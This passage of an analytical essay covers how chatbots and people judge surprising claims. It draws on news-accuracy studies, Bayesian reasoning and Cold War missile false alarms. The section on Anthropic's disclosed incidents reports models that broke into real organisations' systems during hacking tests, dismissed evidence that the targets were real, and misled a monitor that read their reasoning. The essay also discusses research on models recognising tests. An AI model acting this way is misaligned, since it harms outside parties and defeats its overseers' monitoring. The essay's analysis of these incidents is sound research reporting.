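*Wired* attributed the wrong answers to the training cutoff, the date after which a model has no new training text. For the version of ChatGPT in Barrett's test, that was September 2024. CJR disagrees. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in the two days between the tests, so they attribute the wrong answers to ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search.

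The retest shows that a model with an old cutoff can still answer correctly, but it is weaker evidence about what went wrong the first time, because far more articles about the raid existed by 5 January. Marcus also ran brief tests of his own a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's, and found that OpenAI had apparently already fixed the problem. If so, the two answers came from different versions of the service.

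A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computation on it, which could produce an answer from outdated information. In that case, a filter against dubious questions contributed to the false denial.

### Why true news can look false

If a model's training text ends in September 2024, it will contain no report of a January 2026 raid, whether or not the raid took place. The lack of a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds that the raid happened. Perplexity's answer made this mistake by treating Maduro's being president in late 2025 as evidence against his capture in January.

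A model's training gives it a prior, which should be low here because foreign armies seldom capture presidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A user then asks about the capture as if it were a fact, and such a question is 100 times as likely if the capture happened as if it didn't. This raises the probability to about 9%. If a search then finds reports from several news agencies, and that result is 1,000 times as likely if the capture happened, the probability rises to 99%.

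At 9%, doubt is reasonable, but a flat denial is not, since one search could settle the matter. If the model can't search, it can give its cutoff date and say that it can't tell. Telling users they have fallen for misinformation is worse than giving no answer, because it may lead them to distrust accurate reports.

Raising a model's threshold for accepting claims would mostly exchange one kind of mistake for another unless the model also has evidence that separates true claims from false ones. If 40 of 100 startling claims are true, a model that accepts them all wrongly accepts 60, and one that rejects them all wrongly rejects 40. A rule to reject any claim with no earlier record would have stopped chatbots from repeating the invented eye disease, but it would also have made them deny Maduro's capture.

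### Chatbots that do search

With search switched on, chatbots answer most questions about the day's news correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) tested six chatbots for 14 days in February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from the articles of each of six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Every chatbot answered all 2,100 questions, and all had training cutoffs before the test period.

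Overall accuracy was 88.1%, and four chatbots exceeded 90%. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off search, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models could often infer an answer from what they already knew about a topic, but not reliably enough for news.

In a one-day comparison, accuracy also fell from 86.9% when the chatbots were given answer options to about 71% when they had to answer in their own words, as they would for most users.

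Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into eight categories. The table shows the five largest.

| Kind of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no sufficiently relevant page | 38.8% |
| Found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave an answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Overrode the page with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |

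The second category includes a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The Hindi article gave 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%, and a chatbot found the English sources and repeated their figure. Using English sources in place of the Hindi article helps explain why accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. BBC Hindi also carries more local news, which was harder for the chatbots everywhere.

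In 123 of 12,600 answers, or about 1%, the chatbots overrode what they had found. This suggests that they seldom rely on what they learned in training over a relevant page that a search has returned. The exact share is uncertain because all three language models agreed on the category for only 54.5% of the errors.

The study doesn't show how often chatbots fail to search when they should, which CJR suspects happened with Maduro. Its questions gave the current date and its instructions asked for any sources consulted, both of which encouraged the chatbot to search. People typing a quick question on a phone usually don't include a date or ask for sources.

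### Questions that contain a mistake

For four days, Suzgun and colleagues also changed one fact in the premise of each English question. One article reported a think tank's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of a policy programme. The altered question attributed the estimate to a different think tank, the Heritage Foundation. A sixth option let the chatbot reply that it had insufficient information.

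| Chatbot | Ordinary questions, all regions | Noticed the false premise | Correct despite the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5's 19% accuracy is close to the 17% it would get by guessing. Claude often detected a problem but still chose a wrong option, while Grok answered correctly more often than it detected a problem. Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's result to its search, which often found the correct facts even when Grok didn't mention the false ones.

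The altered questions are harsher than most users' mistakes. The test counts an answer of 53% as an error, although it is an accurate figure with the wrong source. The sample is also small, with 100 questions per chatbot.

As in Du and colleagues' experiment, every altered premise was false, so a chatbot that always chose "insufficient information" would look very robust, even though it would have been useless on the day of the raid. The ordinary questions don't offer that option, so they can't expose this behaviour. A better test would add true premises that sound incredible and give every question the same options.

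Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that the same AI systems mistook fake images for real ones and real images for fake ones. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about circulating claims, shortly before publishing their own fact checks. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that a fake picture of the Earth above a moon crater was genuine, and that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. The model couldn't tell which pictures were real, since being too trusting or too suspicious would explain only one of these errors.

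Some answers improved after Full Fact published its article, often because the chatbot now cited it. Those chatbots had a new report to repeat, but nothing suggests that they had become better at judging pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated its mistake about the fire after the article appeared. Grok corrected an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly claimed that he wasn't the mayor of New York.

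The charity gives no total number of questions, so its count can't be turned into an error rate. OpenAI objected that the trial used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service, and gave the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims in a retest. These objections limit what the trial shows about consumer chatbots, but software built on the developer connections could still make the same errors.

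### A simulation connected to the internet

News chatbots can at least look for another account of an event. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, the models had direct access to the systems involved but had been told incorrectly what those systems were.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this happened. The company tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation and had no internet access. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the text. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Neither company knew this, so the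 models received a false report given honestly by a normally reliable source.

Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found that three models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic says it already knew of all four incidents before a large scan of transcripts, and that the scan found no others as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports instead that the company needed the scan to find them.

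| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The target was a real company but belonged to the exercise | Continued in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | The internet was a complete replica, and later that the target was real | Stopped after the second conclusion |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

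So at least three of the models noticed signs that the prompt might be wrong, but they interpreted those signs differently. In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model recognised that the company was real, but wrongly assumed that it was a permitted target because the name matched and the model could reach the site. It almost never questioned this assumption.

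Mythos 5 had a different kind of evidence, from a public software service it was using that had real registration requirements, genuine security certificates and the correct date. Early in the run, it reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was staged, because it didn't recognise the certificates' issuers and the systems' clocks showed 2026.

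This is the same mistake as in the Maduro case. A model whose training text comes mostly from earlier years should expect to meet unfamiliar certificate issuers and later dates in the real world, so neither is evidence of a simulation. When automated programs on outside systems reacted to what Mythos 5 had uploaded, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Because any observation can be explained this way, later observations can't correct the belief that the environment is simulated.

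### Did the models believe the prompt?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It said the prompts had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. In September it partly withdrew this assessment. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models had written about their beliefs, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it.

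In one experiment behind this change, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of individual steps from the incident, without anything that had come before. These copies were much more likely than the original to read the output as coming from a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the observations, unlike the models that failed to make sense of a smartwatch's motion data, but something in the earlier context changed its reading.

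That context contained the statement about the simulation, but also the task and hours of the model's own reasoning, so the comparison can't separate trust in the prompt from reluctance to abandon the task. Rerunning the exercise with only the sentence about internet access removed would separate them better.

In another experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points in the original run, it had responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated.

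These results suggest that the false statement was only part of the problem. A model that thinks there is a 10% chance that its target is real doesn't need to settle the question before stopping, because a 10% chance of attacking a real company is far too high. Given the stakes, Mythos 5 should have continued only if it was nearly certain that the target wasn't real, but it behaved as if it could keep going until it was nearly certain that the target was.

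The model's conclusion could still have been sincere. Anthropic describes its evidence from the model's internal activity as weak, and written reasoning that favours carrying on could reflect a mistaken belief, an excuse, or some of each.

Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, so better information would have helped that model. The research model stopped on its own once it decided that the target was real. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models respond better. But when Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model continued on most attempts, so it may have stopped by luck.

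Mythos 5's account of its surroundings also misled a program that Anthropic tested for detecting reckless behaviour by reading models' written reasoning afterwards. The program would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was possible. It had only the model's report, whereas a record of the network connections would have shown where the traffic was going.

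To compare newer models, Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show what they would do with real targets. METR, which evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents independently. Its November report on AI development at Anthropic is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

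### Telling tests from real use

Researchers study whether models can recognise tests mainly because safety results would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. The newest measurement comes from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, preprint, September 2026), which uses 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions.

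A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the user seems to have a real need or to be measuring the model's performance. Its score for the transcript is:

P(eval) = answers that call it a test / number of questions

If four of five answers call a transcript a test, its score is 0.8. The benchmark uses AUROC to measure how well these scores separate test transcripts from real ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

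The 12 models scored between 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest. Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acts as an agent. The two sets of scores don't show a trend, because the transcripts and questions differ. The choice of questions alone can lower a model's score by up to 0.08.

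AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can do well on it and still mistake many real sessions for tests. In a separate comparison, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, asking two questions about each. About half of the answers called the session a test. The answers also varied with the model that had written the replies, and every judge rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

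False alarms matter more outside the benchmark, where tests are rarer. If a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, then 80% of the conversations it labels as tests really are tests when half of all conversations are. If only 1 in 100 conversations is a test, that share falls to about 4%, and a model that acts on the label will usually be treating real users as part of an experiment.

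These scores probably overstate what a model would notice on its own, since the questions ask about tests directly. They also depend on the model answering honestly, which nobody has verified. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that a model's ability to detect a test can be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently in one.

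Even a perfect score would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the models were in a test, as their prompts said. They needed to know whether the machines they could reach were part of it, since a test conversation can have real consequences. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the exercises began would have helped to reveal the fault. The result of such a check would have depended on how the machines were connected, whatever the prompt said.

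## Missile warnings and the second sensor

In Anthropic's incidents, models mistook real systems for a simulation. On 9 November 1979, American officers faced the reverse problem when a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on their screens as a real one. They had only minutes to judge it, and a mistake in either direction could have been catastrophic. They judged correctly largely because they could check the satellites and radars that should have detected a real attack.

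### An exercise on the warning screens

The warning came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Its computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined data from satellites and radars and sent the results to other command posts. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that screens at Cheyenne Mountain, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland all showed a massive nuclear strike. At least ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

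Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) is a White House aide's cover note to a memo in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter. Test data had entered the live display, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. But the satellites were working normally and had detected none of the launches it showed. The display also showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars, which were working too, detected none.

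Some sensor data also reached other command posts directly. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, therefore noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. An emergency conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, but that is the time until NORAD was confident there was no attack, so the two figures may measure different intervals.

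Popular accounts, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, attribute the alarm to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the tape story a distortion. It says that software simulating an attack was testing NORAD's computers when its output somehow reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The officers on duty had rejected the alarm within minutes, without needing to know its cause.

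A famous telephone call from the period shows how little a person can do with only the warning. According to Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was asleep when his military assistant rang to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski asked for confirmation. The assistant rang back and said 2,200, which made the report more alarming but added no independent evidence if both numbers came from NORAD's computers. A minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president, a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to another false alarm at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better with Brzezinski being asleep, since Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

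### Heat and echoes

The American system used two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, an arrangement called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a missile's burning motor, and ground-based radars detect radio waves reflected by the missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe this as a fundamental design feature that lets officers check ambiguous data from one kind of sensor against the other.

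Most things that fool an infrared sensor will not fool radar, and vice versa. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar track. A dead rocket falling out of orbit does produce a radar track, but there is no rocket flame for the infrared sensor to detect because the motor isn't burning.

A falling rocket caused an alarm on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reports that one of three radars on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. No second radar confirmed the track, which helped persuade the duty officer not to alert more senior officials. Odom adds that a few weeks earlier another radar had reported a track with high confidence. That track was accurate, but the object was space debris. "High confidence" described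 the radar's measurement, but a reader could easily mistake it for confidence that an attack was under way. A second radar might also have tracked the debris and produced the same error, while a satellite would have detected no launch.

Even two kinds of sensor can't show why a missile was launched. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of troop training, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States, according to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Those missiles were real, so satellites and radars could both have reported them correctly.

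Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a higher-level threat assessment conference, and none reached the level that includes the president. Two of the four began when sensors detected real objects, the falling rocket and the Soviet training launch. The other two came from NORAD's own equipment, one from the test data in November 1979 and one from a faulty chip in June 1980.

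The chip was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some zeros to twos. SAC's screen showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers soon rejected the warning. The data directly from the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts received different numbers.

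### What a second alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a second sensor helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any hour is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without an attack. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.001 = 990.

- After one alarm, the odds of an attack are 990 to 999,999, a probability of about 0.1%.
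- After alarms from two independent sensors, they are 990 × 990 to 999,999, or 980,100 to 999,999, a probability of about 50%.

As with the plant operator's warnings, nearly all alarms from one sensor are false. A single sensor would give about nine false alarms a year, while two independent sensors would both give false alarms in the same hour about once a century.

The second figure assumes that the sensors go wrong independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several sensors wrong together. Suppose that half of the first sensor's false alarms come from a fault that also sets off the second:

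chance of two false alarms = 0.001 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0005

likelihood ratio of two alarms = (0.99 × 0.99) / 0.0005 ≈ 1,960

The probability of an attack after two alarms is now only about 0.2%. The table shows how quickly shared faults reduce the value of the second alarm.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms caused by a fault that also sets off the second | Second alarm multiplies the odds by | Probability of an attack after two alarms |
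|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 495 | 33% |
| 1% | 90 | 8% |
| 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.1% |

Adding more sensors with the same weakness doesn't help. If the shared fault sets off ten sensors at once, all ten will give a false alarm in 0.05% of hours. Their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.0005, or 2,000, so the probability of an attack can't rise above 0.2%, however many agree. The false alarm of November 1979 is an extreme example. Screens at several command posts showed the same attack, but the data came from one computer system, so together they were no stronger evidence than a single screen.

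The other sensors' silence resolved that alarm. With the numbers above, if one sensor gives an alarm and an independent one stays silent, the probability of an attack falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the silent sensor is working. If there is a 10% chance that it isn't, the probability falls only to about 1 in 9,000. Brown's statement that the satellites and radars were operating normally was therefore essential evidence. An article hosted by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT argues that the satellites' most important function so far has been to assure policymakers that nobody has launched missiles.

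The probability also depends on the political situation. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes some of the early scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the two countries. In a crisis that raised the prior to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would raise the probability to about 50%. Two alarms from sensors that share half their false alarms would raise it to 66%. An officer who wrongly assumed that the sensors were independent would calculate 99.9%.

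### What Petrov knew in 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that several missiles had left American launch sites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false.

Petrov had good reasons, though none was conclusive. Forden reports that the satellite system had been operating only since the previous year. Petrov's superiors had also told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he later said that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launch before deciding.

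The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* adds that a group of radar operators told Petrov they had registered no missiles, although they were only a support service. Their report may have been weak evidence. Podvig explains that geography prevented Soviet early-warning radars from detecting incoming missiles early, so they could have registered nothing at that point even if the attack had been real.

Petrov did not know what had caused the alarm. RFE/RL quotes him describing "a funny feeling in my gut" and reports that the explanation came later. Sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds had looked like a missile launch, and a computer program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. The designers had tried to prevent the problem by pointing the satellites at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. But that night, according to Forden, the sun, a satellite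 and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflections.

Petrov's argument from the number of missiles worked because the fault happened to look like an implausibly small attack. It would have failed against the November 1979 display, which showed the kind of massive strike he had been told to expect. Forden suggests that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake.

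Podvig's account of Soviet procedure makes this less likely. After an alarm, the leadership could issue a preliminary command, which allowed a launch order to be transmitted but did not itself order a launch. The military would then wait for positive confirmation of the attack, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov's alarm could have led to a preliminary command, but should not have been enough on its own to cause a launch. Almost no documents are available to check this account, so it relies largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

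The Soviet Union later added satellites in a different orbit, apparently to view the missile fields from a second angle. Both sets look for launches from space, but the sun is unlikely to dazzle both at once. They could still share other faults, such as an error in a filtering program they both used. Two sensors can therefore be independent for one fault but not for another.

The two kinds of sensor had opposite roles in 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket whose flight resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine. Forden infers that the Russian satellites, which still watched the American missile fields continuously, showed no attack from there.

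### One sensor in control

Direct sensing can also cause a disaster when nothing checks the reading. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle became too steep, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down to reduce the risk of a stall. MCAS used only one of the two sensors on any given flight.

On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use wrongly indicated a steep angle. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

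The program had the kind of direct reading that the officers at NORAD needed, and nobody had given it a false report. But it could not detect that the reading was wrong, even though a second sensor on the other side of the nose would have shown a very different angle. Boeing later changed the software to compare the two sensors and keep MCAS from acting when their readings differ by a large amount.

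Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is right, but in this case it doesn't have to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The comparison also offers little protection when something such as ice makes both sensors wrong in the same way.

### The costs of waiting for confirmation

The most obvious drawback of waiting for a second sensor is the delay. Hart and Goldwater explain that in a real attack, the satellites would report first and the radars minutes later. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. During the alarm of 3 October 1979, Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He noted that his office could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

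How much the delay matters depends on what a country would lose by waiting. In 1979 the United States had recently added an option to launch its land-based missiles while under attack, before incoming warheads could destroy them. Odom objected in a memo that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this (National Security Archive, 2019). Bruce Blair likewise argued that the option weakened the earlier safeguard of waiting for confirmation (summarised in National Security Archive, 2012).

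Soviet planners accepted the delay to get more certainty. A nuclear explosion leaves little doubt about an attack, but waiting for one means letting the first missiles hit. According to Podvig, the planners expected enough weapons to survive for retaliation. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned a nuclear response to reliable data about a missile launch, although Podvig cautions that this does not make it the preferred option.

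Requiring a second sensor to confirm an alarm can also cause officers to miss a real attack. If two independent sensors each detect 99% of attacks, both will detect only about 98%, so the share missed doubles from 1% to about 2%. That share is larger if one sensor is weaker. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged the Russian system apparently capable of detecting a massive attack but not reliable for single launches. Lowering the detection threshold would catch more single launches but also produce more alarms from harmless sources.

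When the sensors disagree, someone has to interpret the disagreement. Hart and Goldwater found signs of confusion in June 1980 even after officers had recognised the data as false. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed false data. An enemy might exploit such confusion by feeding false warnings into the system before attacking.

Requiring less evidence for steps that are easy to reverse is one way to reduce these problems. Bomber crews can start their engines on an uncertain warning and shut them down again, but nobody can recall a launched missile. After the June alarms, SAC's duty officer was told to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

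Even a direct connection to a sensor can deliver false data, because the sensor's own computers can pass it on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a March test at a radar site that was not yet in operation. The system treated a simulated target as real, and NORAD convened a conference. NORAD built a separate facility for developing and testing software to keep tests away from live warnings. GAO expected the facility to prevent a repeat of November 1979.

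Brown told Carter that the November alarm had vindicated the system, because people had used the available checks to correct the computer's mistake. Scott Sagan, a scholar whom the National Security Archive cites, instead saw the alarms as signs of deeper design problems. He argued that a false warning during a political crisis, or at the same time as a Soviet missile test, could have had worse results. The November record supports Brown's claim that the checks worked that day. But a few correct decisions in fairly calm conditions are weak evidence of what officers would do in a crisis, when an attack would also be more plausible.

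### What a model could learn from the warning alone

A language model that received only the text of these warnings might have detected the error in June 1980, because, according to Forden, the number of missiles jumped from two to zero to 200. If it had the messages to several command posts, it could also have detected that they conflicted. In 1983, a model with only the text could have made Petrov's argument about the five missiles, which requires only general knowledge of how a nuclear war might start.

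In November 1979, a language model could not have recognized the false alarm just by reading the warning carefully, because the test data described a realistic attack. The model could have said that false alarms are far more common than nuclear attacks. That would have been a good reason to look for confirmation, but it would be just as true during a real attack.

The text could not show whether a satellite had detected a burning motor or whether the radars were working. A model with tools could have requested those readings, but it might then have given them too little weight, as models did with the smart-home logs. It would also have needed information about how the data reached the tool, because a query to NORAD's processed display would have returned the same false attack labelled as a tool result.

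The officers would have had to know this too, because a model that read only NORAD's display and agreed that an attack was under way would have added no evidence to the first warning.

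## People who have only a message to go on

A person who receives only a warning message is in much the same position as a model that reads only NORAD's display. The officers of November 1979 could check satellites and radars, so their success is weak evidence of how well people judge a message by itself. Psychologists have studied that question since at least the early 1950s. They agree that people sometimes take false statements for true ones, but disagree about whether the cause is automatic belief or reasonable guessing.

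### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair comparison, people and models would read the same text, have the same time to answer, gain the same from expressing doubt, and have no way to check whether the text is true. Everyday comparisons usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Someone who hears from a colleague that tank 4 is overheating also hears the colleague's voice and may know that the colleague tends to exaggerate, while a model gets only the sentence. But a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, while students in a psychology experiment may have nine seconds.

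The reward for doubt is easy to overlook. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *c* points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If *p* is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). Answering is therefore worthwhile only when:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If wrong answers cost nothing, it always pays to guess. If they cost three points, it pays only above 75%.

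Many experiments don't let people answer "I don't know." A listener who thinks that 60% of the statements are true, but can't tell which, does best by marking every statement true. That looks like complete credulity, although the listener is unsure about each one. The smartwatch and caption experiments also forced models to choose.

### Believing first and doubting later

Descartes thought that people can understand a statement before deciding whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement means accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares Spinoza's view to a library that labels only its fiction, so a new novel without a label looks like non-fiction until a librarian has read it.

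The two views predict the same final judgement if people have time to finish, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted them. They showed 35 students 28 made-up statements supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most statements, the screen showed the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later, students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" with one of four buttons: true, false, no information or never seen.

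| Statement | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Other two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no interruption | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True, interrupted | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False, no interruption | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| False, interrupted | 33% | 35% | 32% |

The interruption hardly affected answers about true statements but reduced correct answers about false ones from 55% to 35%. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that students had already accepted the statements, and that the tone kept them from taking the extra step of rejecting the false ones.

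The table only partly supports this conclusion. Of the 20 percentage points lost, 12 went to "true" and 8 to the other two answers. If students had believed every interrupted statement, they would have called nearly all of them true, but they called only a third of the false ones true. Each student also saw only two interrupted false statements. Even if interruption had no effect, chance would produce a change as large as the one from 21% to 33% in "true" answers about 7% of the time.

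Gilbert and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that students guess "true" when they don't recognise a statement. The test included statements the students had never seen, and they called 8% of these false and only 3% true.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then tested whether false statements affect decisions, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants acted as judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half of the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a row of moving numbers. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, these distracted participants recommended about 11 years in prison when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 5.83 years when they made it seem less serious. The other participants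 recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years.

### Automatic belief or a forced guess

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, argue that Gilbert's result depends on the statements he chose. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells a student almost nothing, because a twyrin could still be anything else. The student can only remember the original statement with a note that it is false, and an interruption can easily stop the student from making that note. But learning that someone does not own a television suggests something about that person, which the student can remember instead.

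One experiment used 20 students and 48 statements about people in photographs. Interrupting the students made them misremember false statements as true only when knowing that a statement was false told them little about the person, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast".

A second experiment, with 16 students, measured belief less directly. People recognise a word faster if they have just been thinking of something related. After reading that a person thinks things turn out for the best, students decided whether a string of letters such as "optimist" was a word. They took 626 milliseconds on average when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false, and 698 when they hadn't yet learned which it was. The average for unlabelled statements was much closer to the average for false statements than to the one for true statements, the opposite of what we would expect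 if people treated unlabelled statements as true.

Prior knowledge also matters. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with a preregistered design and varied how plausible the statements were. Gilbert's bias did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to register as false at first. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, in *You don't have to believe*, note that most of the evidence for Gilbert's account comes from fictitious facts, which people could not check against what they knew.

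The answers people are allowed to give may explain some of the remaining bias. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, found a truth bias when people had to answer true or false, but not when they could say they were undecided. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, tested the same idea with Gilbert's interruption method. Students watched silent eight-second videos of speakers, learned whether each was lying, and later had to recall it. Interruption made students more likely to say "truth" when they had to choose between "truth" and "lie". It had no such effect on students who could also answer "unsure", although they used that answer only 10% of the time.

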